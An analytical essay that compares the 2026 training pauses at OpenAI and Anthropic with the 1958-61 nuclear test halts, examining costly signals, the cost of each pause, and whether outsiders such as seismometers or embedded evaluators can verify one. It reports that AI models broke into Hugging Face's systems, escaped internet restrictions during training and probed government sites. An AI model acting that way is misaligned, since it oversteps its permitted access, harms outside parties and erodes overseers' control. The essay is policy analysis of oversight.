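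Now suppose the pause is expensive, so only 10% of opportunists announce one. They make 70 announcements, while the number of sincere ones stays at 240. The observer's belief that an announcement is sincere rises to about 77%.

A more distrustful observer thinks only 5% of the parties are sincere, which is 50 in 1,000. Of these, 40 announce the expensive pause, and so do 95 of the 950 opportunists. This observer therefore puts the chance that a party announcing the pause is sincere at about 30%.

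So two people can see the same expensive pause, agree on its cost, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether the speaker is sincere, because they started with different beliefs. Both treat the pause as equally strong evidence, since sincere parties are eight times as likely as opportunists to announce it. The sceptic would need a second sign, independent of the first and equally strong, to also reach about 77% confidence that the speaker is sincere.

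When a pause is expensive, silence also becomes evidence that a party is insincere. In the first example, 60 of the 300 sincere parties and 630 of the 700 opportunists do not announce an expensive pause. An observer who began at 30% should then put the chance that a silent party is sincere at only about 9%. That distrust also falls on the 60 sincere parties that could not bear the cost of stopping.

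### Reassuring a distrustful rival

The sincere party may also hesitate to pause because its rival could take advantage. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Kydd's 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, develops this idea. Its main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who withdrew Soviet power from Europe in steps, often without asking for anything in return, and eventually reassured even very suspicious Western observers.

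*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents Kydd's model as a two-player game. Each player is either benign or hostile, and neither knows the other's type. In each of two rounds, they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. If both refuse, each gets 0. A player who cooperates while the other refuses gets −1. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other's cooperation, while a hostile player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation.

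Both kinds of player therefore lose the same amount when a rival exploits them, but a hostile player who cooperates also gives up a chance to exploit the rival. The stakes of the first round determine whether this difference shows in the players' behavior. If the stakes are trivial, a hostile player will cooperate to win trust, then cheat in the second round. If they are very large, even a benign player will not dare to cooperate.

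Let t be the chance that the other side is benign, and a the size of the first round compared with the second. By cooperating first, a hostile player gives up a and gains a chance, worth 2t, to exploit a trusting partner later. It will refuse if a is greater than 2t. A benign player risks losing a to a hostile partner, but gains a with a benign one, and can then expect 2t from cooperating in the second round. When t is below one half, first-round cooperation separates the two kinds of player if

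2t < a < 2t / (1 − 2t)

At 30% trust, the first round can be from 0.6 to 1.5 times the size of the second. At 5% trust, it has to be between 0.10 and about 0.11 times the size. Kydd wrote that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", and the formula is consistent with this because there is always some suitable first step. But at very low trust the range is so narrow that real governments, which cannot measure any of these quantities, would find it only by luck.

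Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the game for money. The computer assigned each player's type and told both players the odds that the other was benign, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. When the first round was a fifth the size of the second, benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves. When it was twice the size, they made nearly 85%. Players' trust in a partner who cooperated also rose more when cooperating had been riskier.

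But at the lowest level of trust, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even when the first round was a middling size that should have worked. These players had no history with each other and only about a dollar at stake in most decisions. Governments also bring older suspicions to an announcement, which can make a concession look worse because a rival made it.

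### What the Soviet halt cost

The Soviet test halt of April 1958 did not come close to meeting the separation condition. The Soviet Union won its propaganda victory on the first day, while any losses from not testing would come later. Because the halt followed a completed test series, an opportunist could have made the same announcement and lost almost nothing.

The release clause also made the promise easy to break. Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states generally avoid tying their hands. The book is about threats to go to war, where governments want to be able to stay out of a war they shouldn't fight, but the Soviet decree shows the same preference for being able to back out.

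The sacrifice grew with each month without testing. A test in May might have taught the scientists little that they could use at once. But after analysing the spring results, they would have had new designs and no way to test them, and by the following spring a whole series of tests would have been waiting.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a sincere government goes any half-year without testing 95% of the time. An opportunist does so 90% of the time in the first half-year, when waiting is easy, 60% in the second and 30% in the third. An observer who starts out 30% confident that the government is sincere should be 31% confident after six months without a test, 42% after a year and 69% after eighteen months.

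The Soviet Union resumed testing after six months. On these figures, an observer would have learned almost nothing about Soviet sincerity from the pause. The observer could not have learned much from the resumption either, because a sincere government might also have resumed testing after watching the American test series.

The second Soviet abstention is better evidence, because it lasted almost three years, long enough to delay several generations of designs. If Killian was right that further testing would help the Soviet programme more than the American one, Moscow also gave up more than Washington by stopping. But the United States and Britain had stopped too, and a Soviet test would have freed them to resume. Even a cynical Soviet government had some reason to wait, so its restraint is weaker evidence of good intentions than it would have been if the United States had kept testing.

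The American halt also began just after a large series of tests, and its first months required little sacrifice. In August 1959, Eisenhower overruled opposition to extending it. That opposition, which reached the press, was some evidence that the halt had begun to require more. A government could stage such a quarrel, but it would be hard to keep up.

The longer the American and Soviet governments went without nuclear tests, the more they gave up, which made their restraint more convincing but also harder to continue. By 1961 both had gone without tests for longer than an opportunist would have found comfortable, and each had more to gain from resuming. An observer who had rightly concluded by that summer that the Soviet halt was genuine would still have been wrong to expect it to last, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in September.

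### What cost cannot settle

Yoder argues that cost is better at showing a state's determination than its good intentions. A state can show it will fight by buying weapons, which also help it if war comes, but to show it is peaceful it usually has to make itself weaker, which even peaceful states fear. Voters are also more likely to punish a leader for giving in to an adversary than for breaking a promise of restraint, and experiments have found little or no penalty for breaking one. Yoder adds that a state whose power is growing has reason to behave well until it no longer needs to. Similarly, a pause by a company in second place is weak evidence of what it would do with a commanding lead.

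The kind of cost therefore matters as well as its size. Spending a fortune on a new safety institute shows that a company is rich and serious, but not what it is serious about. Giving up training time worth the same amount tells observers more about the company's aims, because training time is what an opportunist in the AI race most wants. Yoder concludes that reassurance is harder than showing resolve, but not impossible. AI companies may have an advantage over states in providing it, since some of their employees and customers care about safety and would object to a broken pause, whereas hawkish voters might welcome it if their government broke a test halt.

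A party that takes an expensive action may still be bluffing if the action is also useful to it, as Slantchev (2005) showed in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*. Mobilising an army costs money whatever happens next, but it also improves the chances of winning, and in Slantchev's model some states that mobilise are bluffing. Similarly, a company that pauses for six weeks to work on its security also protects its own secrets from competitors, which benefits it even if it never cared about safety.

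The Bayesian example allows for bluffers. Of the 310 parties that announced the expensive pause, 70 were opportunists, yet the announcement still substantially raised the confidence of an observer who began at 30%. It would lose most of its value as evidence if the prize were so large that most opportunists would pay for a pause to win it. Some people in the industry think the winner of the AI race will gain enormous power, and anyone who agrees should be less convinced by a pause that costs a few hundred million dollars in sales.

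Observers may also misjudge the cost. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, or from companies in other countries, and that officials can misread a signal if they do not understand the technology behind it. In the Bayesian example, if the 30% observer mistakes the costly pause for a low-cost one, their belief rises only to 36% instead of 77%.

Anthropic's first well-known act of restraint shows how hard the cost is to establish. The company held back its Claude chatbot until a competitor had released something similar, and Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated the revenue it might have lost as an installment cost. Amodei has since said that the decision lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. He may well be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened if Claude had come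 out first. As chief executive, he also benefits if people believe the sacrifice was large, so his estimate is partly cheap talk.

A company could publish its training schedule and sales forecasts so that outsiders could check its estimate, but this would also help its competitors. CSET describes a similar tension between openness and the need for privacy and security. Without such figures, observers have to judge from circumstances, as the Americans did in 1958, and they can reach opposite answers depending on how long they expect the halt to last. In April, it seemed to Eisenhower that the Soviets were giving up little by halting, while Killian's reasoning implies that they would have given up a lot in a long halt.

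## What the AI companies stopped in 2026 and what it cost them

The cost of a pause depends on what stopped, for how long, and what the company's researchers and computers did in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed two pauses between August and November 2026, none of which stopped all work on new models.

| Pause | What stopped | What went on | Cause | When the company disclosed it |
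|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, with no new start date | Smaller training runs, other research, products | A breach by its models, and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks | In pieces from late July, in full on 18 August |
| Anthropic, around August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models, for several weeks | Training outside those environments | Incidents during testing | Around 1 September, when most of the work had resumed |
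| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | One training run, then training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | ChatGPT and outside developers' access | A model in training got past internet restrictions | 25 September, while under way |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Research and existing products | No incident | 30 November, near the start |

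### OpenAI's summer halt

Three of the four pauses came after models got onto the live internet during tests or training and did things there that nobody had authorised. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. By 30 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also pausing development of Astra, an unreleased model.

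OpenAI published its full account on 18 August, after the two-week halt in reinforcement learning had ended. It wrote that immediately after the breach, it had stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed its research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

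OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Many jobs involving Astra or cyberattack research were also on hold until they met a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment jobs to the more secure systems first. Meanwhile, it continued smaller training runs and evaluations to check its safeguards, as well as other research and work on customer products, Fortune (2026) reported.

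OpenAI said it slowed down because of the breach and because it had preliminary evidence that Astra, which was not involved in the breach, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skill in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Fortune noted that the framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, so part of the summer halt fulfilled an earlier promise. It was also the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

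### Anthropic's pause and its claim not to need one

Anthropic first responded to OpenAI's statement by saying it had no need to do the same. According to Axios, it said its safety guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also reported that Anthropic did not think it had to slow down.

About two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training after all. Axios reported that the company had stopped training its unreleased models for several weeks in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises a task and earns rewards. By the time of the disclosure most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or better monitoring tools.

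The incidents that led to this pause became public between late July and 4 August. If Anthropic stopped the environments soon afterwards, they were probably still stopped when the company said it did not need to slow down.

The two statements can both be true, because the pause covered only part of one stage of training. Press accounts made it sound broader. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had "paused training of unreleased models", while the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), described a freeze on some environments and a halt to inessential training. The narrower description fits better with Anthropic's insistence that it had not needed to slow down. A company can stop training in its riskiest environments, continue pretraining and training in safer environments, and release its next model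 roughly on schedule. Anthropic's pause of some training in August therefore doesn't show that its development as a whole slowed.

The claim about guardrails is harder to defend. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to an operational security failure and to two alignment problems in the model, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. Nolan explained the motivated reasoning by saying that the model kept believing it was in a simulation after it had seen evidence that it was on the live internet. Anthropic could reply that the model was deliberately run without its cyber safeguards for the tests, so the guardrails had no chance to work. But the company also judged some of its own training environments too risky to keep running, which is a need to pause in any ordinary sense.

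### OpenAI's eleven days

OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts it as the company's second in three months. OpenAI stopped a training run in which a model had got past its internet restrictions. For its most capable models, it then extended the halt to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Inference means running a trained model, and tool use includes executing code or searching the web. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had tested the system further.

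That sentence is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models. If it applies to the whole list, OpenAI stopped only training in which models use tools, and pretraining, in which models mostly learn to predict text, could have continued. In that case, the second pause would have been much smaller than most headlines suggested.

OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, while it was under way. 北京商报 reported that ChatGPT users and developers who build on OpenAI's models saw no change. OpenAI said it would not restart the run in which the incident happened and would begin a new one with more alignment measures.

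OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). That count starts on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped a single training run. OpenAI widened the pause within the next five days, so the wider pause lasted between six and 11 days.

OpenAI made the resumption public only on 23 October, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Until then, for about three weeks, even careful readers of the news would have thought that OpenAI's most advanced training was still on hold, and a rival deciding how to respond could have made the same mistake.

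### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

The November delay differs from the other three pauses because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as proactive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, had complained to Nolan in September that companies were making "ad hoc decisions to slow down" and still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. Anthropic presented its delay as time to work on such controls.

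*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and that the delay did not affect the models it was already selling. If the delay is exactly six weeks, pretraining was originally due to start between 20 and 30 November, so the delay had hardly begun when Amodei announced it. He said it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

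Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This pause will affect customers sooner than the delay in pretraining will.

In the same announcement, Anthropic made a promise about how it will use its future models. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, for example to write code that filters training data. In full recursive self-improvement, each model would build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks models may soon be capable of this and that it would be dangerous for any company to let them.

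Amodei's remedy is a waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. He called this an experiment. He wants the law to require every frontier company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, and to let a government agency extend the wait. As worded, his proposal covers only work on the capabilities of future models, so a company could apparently sell the new model or use it for safety research from the first day.

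### Why six weeks may amount to three days

Lotz reported that both companies have acknowledged that they lose ground to competitors when they slow down. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The six-week delay could well have used up a substantial part of that lead. It would be half of a three-month lead, for instance.

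The AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI progress, gave a much smaller estimate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks.

The gap exists mainly because research continues while pretraining is paused. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can still look for better training methods, test them on small models, and improve the models they already have. When the large run starts in January, it will use whatever they have found.

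Suppose, as an illustration, that Anthropic would have finished the run in March but will now finish it 42 days later, and that the extra research makes the finished model as good as the one the company would otherwise have had 39 days after the original finish. Customers wait six weeks longer for a new model, but the company reaches that level of capability only three days later than it would have without the delay.

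Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they are measuring different things. Anthropic goes six weeks without a model it could have used and sold, while dangerous capabilities arrive two or three days later than they otherwise would. The delay in dangerous capabilities is what matters to someone who supports a pause to buy time. The six weeks matters more for judging whether Anthropic is sincere, because that depends mainly on what the company loses.

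Even for Anthropic, though, six weeks probably overstates the loss. The January run should produce a better model than the November run would have, and the better model should make up for part of the sales lost during the delay. Anthropic would lose more if a rival released a comparable model in those weeks and kept the customers it won.

Lifland's estimate is the middle of a wide range of possible outcomes, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. Nobody can check it against earlier cases, since AI companies have announced few such delays and never published what would have happened without them. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, so one would expect it to find a limited delay inadequate. But the argument that continuing research offsets most of the delay doesn't depend on that view, and the true figure would have to be several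 times Lifland's estimate to change the conclusion.

The estimate also depends on Anthropic's researchers working much as before, but the company is moving many of them to safety work. If that leaves fewer people improving capabilities, Anthropic will slow down more than it would from the pretraining delay alone.

### Why a two-week wait may matter more

Lifland expects the 14-day waiting period to have more effect than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up throughout takeoff, the AI Futures Project's term for the period in which AI rapidly takes over the work of improving AI. The estimated median delay from the 14-day wait is about 2 weeks for an AI system as good at AI research as the best humans, which would fully automate the field, and about 4 weeks for a system that can do nearly all white-collar work. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law would delay these systems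 by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

The first milestone slips by roughly one waiting period and the second by nearly two. That makes sense if each new model speeds up the research that leads to the next. A waiting period delays researchers' access to each new model, while delaying one pretraining run leaves them with all the tools they already had.

Each wait should delay research by less than its full length, because the researchers still have the previous model to help them. But the delays add up over several generations of models, and there are more generations before the second milestone than before the first. The delay per generation probably also grows. Going without a successor for two weeks matters little if the current model does a tenth of the research, but it could hold up most of the company's progress if models do nearly all of it.

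These larger figures depend on more assumptions than the estimate of 2 to 3 days. For the longer waiting period, Lifland assumed that the rule took effect in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, and called this assumption generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to improve its models in steps that are each too small for the rule to cover. A regulator would then have to decide when several small steps added up to a large one.

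The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that the wait becomes permanent, but so far Anthropic has promised only to try it. If Anthropic drops the wait after one model, the effect will be closer to a few days than to 2 or 4 weeks. And if a competitor is nearly as advanced and does not wait, Anthropic's delay will make little difference to when the world gets dangerous AI.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is between about a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei asks the government to impose on everyone. A company that expects its rivals to keep racing has an obvious reason to accept a shorter wait alone than under a common rule. Still, Anthropic has so far taken on a fairly small part of the burden of its own proposal. Lifland called the 14-day commitment "non-negligible" and saw some value in practising the technique before anyone needs it on a larger scale.

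### What OpenAI lost

OpenAI has described its losses twice without giving figures. In August it wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They were arguing that the industry needs shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind, and a pause that set OpenAI back supports that argument.

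OpenAI's new systems monitor models during reinforcement learning and testing. The company estimated that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the proportion varies a good deal between jobs. The Next Web reported that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers. Unlike the two-week halt, this expense continues as long as the monitoring does, so it may be the larger sacrifice.

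The abandoned training run is another real loss, because OpenAI had already used computer time on it when it decided to start again. How much it lost depends on how far the run had got, which the company did not disclose.

Other evidence suggests that the summer halt did OpenAI limited harm. In mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold, the company's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, according to company figures reported by Fortune (2026). The figures show that research continued at a high rate, but they don't prove that the halt did no harm, because researchers who cannot start a large run may do more small experiments instead.

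OpenAI had released Astra as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, about five weeks after it said it was pausing work on the model. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier.

A White House official told Axios in August that OpenAI planned to delay the release. But OpenAI had not published a release date before the pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra came out five weeks late, a few days late, or on time. The shortage of computing power also makes the company's losses harder to estimate. A company with more customers than it can serve may be able to serve them with some of the computers freed by a training pause, in which case it loses less than the idle training time would suggest.

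The September pause was shorter but may have been more disruptive per day. OpenAI stopped its most capable models from using tools, under a broad definition of tool use. Its researchers rely on AI agents to run and troubleshoot experiments, and Fortune reported that several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now handled much of the work. If the pause took away the best of these agents, it slowed the research itself, which Anthropic's pretraining delay largely doesn't affect.

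The September pause set OpenAI back by at most about 11 days, plus whatever it lost on the abandoned run and in restarting work. The true figure is probably lower, since researchers still had older models and could do work that needed no tools. But even a delay of four or five days would exceed Lifland's estimate of the delay from Anthropic's six-week pause. The comparison is rough, and Lifland did not model OpenAI's pause, but it does show that a short halt to research can delay progress more than a long halt to pretraining.

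### Moving staff to safety work

Both companies also put more people on safety and security. OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Nolan reported in September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company then moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in the months before the November announcement, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

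The three groups total more than 250 people if they do not overlap, but they do not represent the same kind of sacrifice. The product engineers began moving in April, before the summer's incidents and pauses, so their move cannot count as a sacrifice made for any pause. Because they came from product teams, losing them would delay new features more than new models.

The staff who moved in the autumn came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, the teams that make Anthropic's models more capable and run them. An opportunistic company would be most reluctant to give up these people. Some of them would have had less to do while pretraining was on hold, so Anthropic could have lent them to a safety team for six weeks with little disruption. But Nolan reported that the dozens who moved first would stay in their new work indefinitely. If the next 100 stay as well, Anthropic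 will be without their work on its models long after pretraining resumes, and the staff moves may set it back more than the delay.

That holds only if their new jobs really differ from their old ones, and better alignment can also make a model more useful to customers. Anthropic also hasn't said how many people it is hiring into the teams they left. Replacing a hundred specialists would be slow and expensive, but Anthropic could afford to try. It had just raised $81 billion, according to the Associated Press, in the largest stock market debut on record.

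### How investors reacted

Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement on 30 November. In September, Nolan wrote that the company was reportedly preparing for a trillion-dollar listing. At that valuation, a 7% rise would add about $70 billion.

The rise is some evidence that investors expected the six-week delay to do Anthropic's business little harm, since anyone who thought it would make the company fall behind its competitors would have had good reason to sell. Investors may have thought the next model was far enough away for six weeks not to matter, or that a safer model would sell better and attract less trouble from regulators.

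A single morning's trading can't establish much more than that. The shares had been on the market for only 11 days, and newly listed shares often move sharply. Rumours had also spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and investors who believed them might have bought the shares for that reason, whatever they thought of the delay. The opening price reflects only the day's first trades, made before most people had time to read an essay of more than 4,000 words.

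## Whether outsiders can check that a pause is real

Any estimate of what OpenAI and Anthropic gave up by pausing assumes that the pauses happened as described, and nearly all the descriptions came from the companies themselves. A foreign government checking a pause in nuclear testing in 1958 had more evidence, because it could detect most tests from thousands of kilometres away without the testing country's help.

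### Detecting a nuclear test from abroad

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium into a mixture of radioactive substances that decay at different, known rates. If the bomb goes off in the open air, the wind carries some of this debris abroad. Aircraft can collect it on filter paper, and chemists can use the proportions of the different substances to estimate when the bomb exploded and learn something about it. In September 1949, an American aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska picked up debris from the first Soviet bomb, and President Truman announced the explosion before Moscow did.

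Debris from an underground explosion can stay trapped, so outsiders have to rely on the waves the explosion sends through the earth. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards, so the first movement at every seismometer is away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and the first movement is outwards at some stations and inwards at others. Comparing these movements fails when background noise hides the first movement of a weak signal. A small explosion then looks much like one of the thousands of small earthquakes that happen every year.

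The United States set off its first fully contained underground nuclear explosion, Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957. The following March, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) said that no seismometer more than 250 miles away had recorded it. The journalist I. F. Stone asked the government's earthquake experts, who told him that stations as far away as Alaska, about 2,300 miles from the test, had detected it. The AEC then corrected its statement. Stone could catch the mistake because earthquake stations record tremors regardless of their cause.

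Explosions at very high altitude were also easy to miss. In August and September 1958, the United States secretly exploded three small bombs high above the South Atlantic. The public did not find out until the *New York Times* reported the tests the following March.

In the summer of 1958, experts meeting in Geneva proposed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships, with aircraft to sample the air. They concluded that the network would have a good chance of detecting nuclear explosions as small as 1 to 5 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. They expected that the posts would not be able to distinguish 20 to 100 earthquakes a year from underground explosions of 5 kilotons or more, so they wanted inspectors to be able to visit the sites.

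This soon looked too optimistic. The Nevada tests of October 1958 produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, and American officials came to think the network could reliably identify underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons. In 1959, American physicists also calculated that a bomb exploded inside a huge cavity might appear hundreds of times smaller than it was.

Both objections concerned small or elaborately hidden tests. The Soviet Union could not have secretly repeated the large series of open-air tests it had completed in March 1958. Eisenhower was right that it could conduct some kinds of tests in secret, but outsiders could check most of what the halt covered without inspectors.

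### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1986 the Soviet government let foreigners check its unilateral halt to nuclear testing from inside the country. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped the tests in August 1985. The following May, the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed to set up seismic stations near the two countries' test sites. American scientists started the first one in July at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site, and later added two more.

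A seismometer that close can pick up much weaker signals than one in Norway or Alaska. The scientists also found that the region's hard rock carried high-frequency waves well, which suggested that a network inside the Soviet Union could detect very small explosions. A private group ran the instruments, so people who distrusted both governments could ask a third party.

The scientists depended on their hosts' permission, however. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made them switch off their instruments during the tests. This barely reduced the instruments' value as a check on the halt, because an order to switch them off would have suggested that a test was coming.

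### Why a training halt leaves no public trace

A company that halts a training run can use the same chips to serve customers, run experiments or train a different model. Its data centres can then draw about as much power and give off about as much heat as before, so satellite images and electricity bills are weak evidence of whether the pause is real.

Detailed power readings might show somewhat more. In pretraining, the power use of thousands of chips rises and falls together, whereas the power used to serve customers varies with the time of day. But a company can smooth out these swings. Reinforcement learning is even harder to recognise, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts at a task, which looks much like answering customers. An outsider with good instruments would therefore have a better chance of checking Anthropic's delay in pretraining than OpenAI's summer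 halt in reinforcement learning.

Testing a finished model is not much help in checking a pause either. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests are no better at showing when a company started or stopped training.

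Anthropic's November delay is hard for outsiders to check. The LessWrong commenter who suspected that it fell in a natural gap between training runs asked whether anyone could know if it was safety-washing, which means presenting ordinary or self-serving conduct as a safety measure. No reply to StanislavKrym's post offered evidence about what Anthropic's computers were doing.

A sceptic might suspect that Anthropic secretly began pretraining in November, or that it never planned to begin before January. An inspector with access to all the company's computers could settle the first suspicion, but no monitoring during the delay can settle the second, because it is about what Anthropic would otherwise have done.

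Nuclear monitoring had the same limitation, since a seismometer cannot record a cancelled test. But foreign governments had detected earlier Soviet tests, so they knew how long the gaps between test series usually were and could judge whether a new gap was unusual. AI companies seldom publish when they start pretraining, so outsiders don't know how long the gap between runs usually is.

### What embedded evaluators can see

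An embedded evaluator is an outside safety reviewer who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called embedding evaluators the key step in making any slowdown commitment verifiable, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for other companies. He compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

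METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has gone further than any other evaluator. At first, companies gave it access for short periods to study particular questions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR also lists a three-week exercise at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, in which its staff looked for weaknesses in the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents.

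On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company gave six METR employees equipment and workspace but can still require them to leave out some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

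That is an improvement on METR's earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

METR's most relevant work for checking a pause is its study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and seeing internal data on training compute (the computing used to train models), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3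 times or as high as 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, so it must have seen enough of the company's records to follow that growth over time.

The study also shows how much an outsider gains from seeing internal figures. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read the private version of the same report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR also learned when unreleased models became available to most of Anthropic's staff. An evaluator could use such dates to estimate the usual time between the company's models, and so judge whether a gap of several weeks is normal.

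Readers had to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. It discloses at the start that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and midway through the study it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

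Dropping that check is not evidence that Anthropic had something to hide, since deciding what counts as safety work is difficult and METR had not reached any conclusion. But if a company can cancel a check partway through, it can do so because it expects an unfavorable result.

### How far OpenAI's access goes

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four groups that test or study AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but finds their access narrower than Altman promised.

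METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR's staff can test versions of the model saved during training, read records of its behaviour, and set their own priorities within that run. This should help them find misbehaviour, but they would not learn from it whether OpenAI had another run going elsewhere. To confirm that a company has stopped something, an evaluator has to look everywhere the company could be doing it, which is why the Geneva experts wanted posts on every continent.

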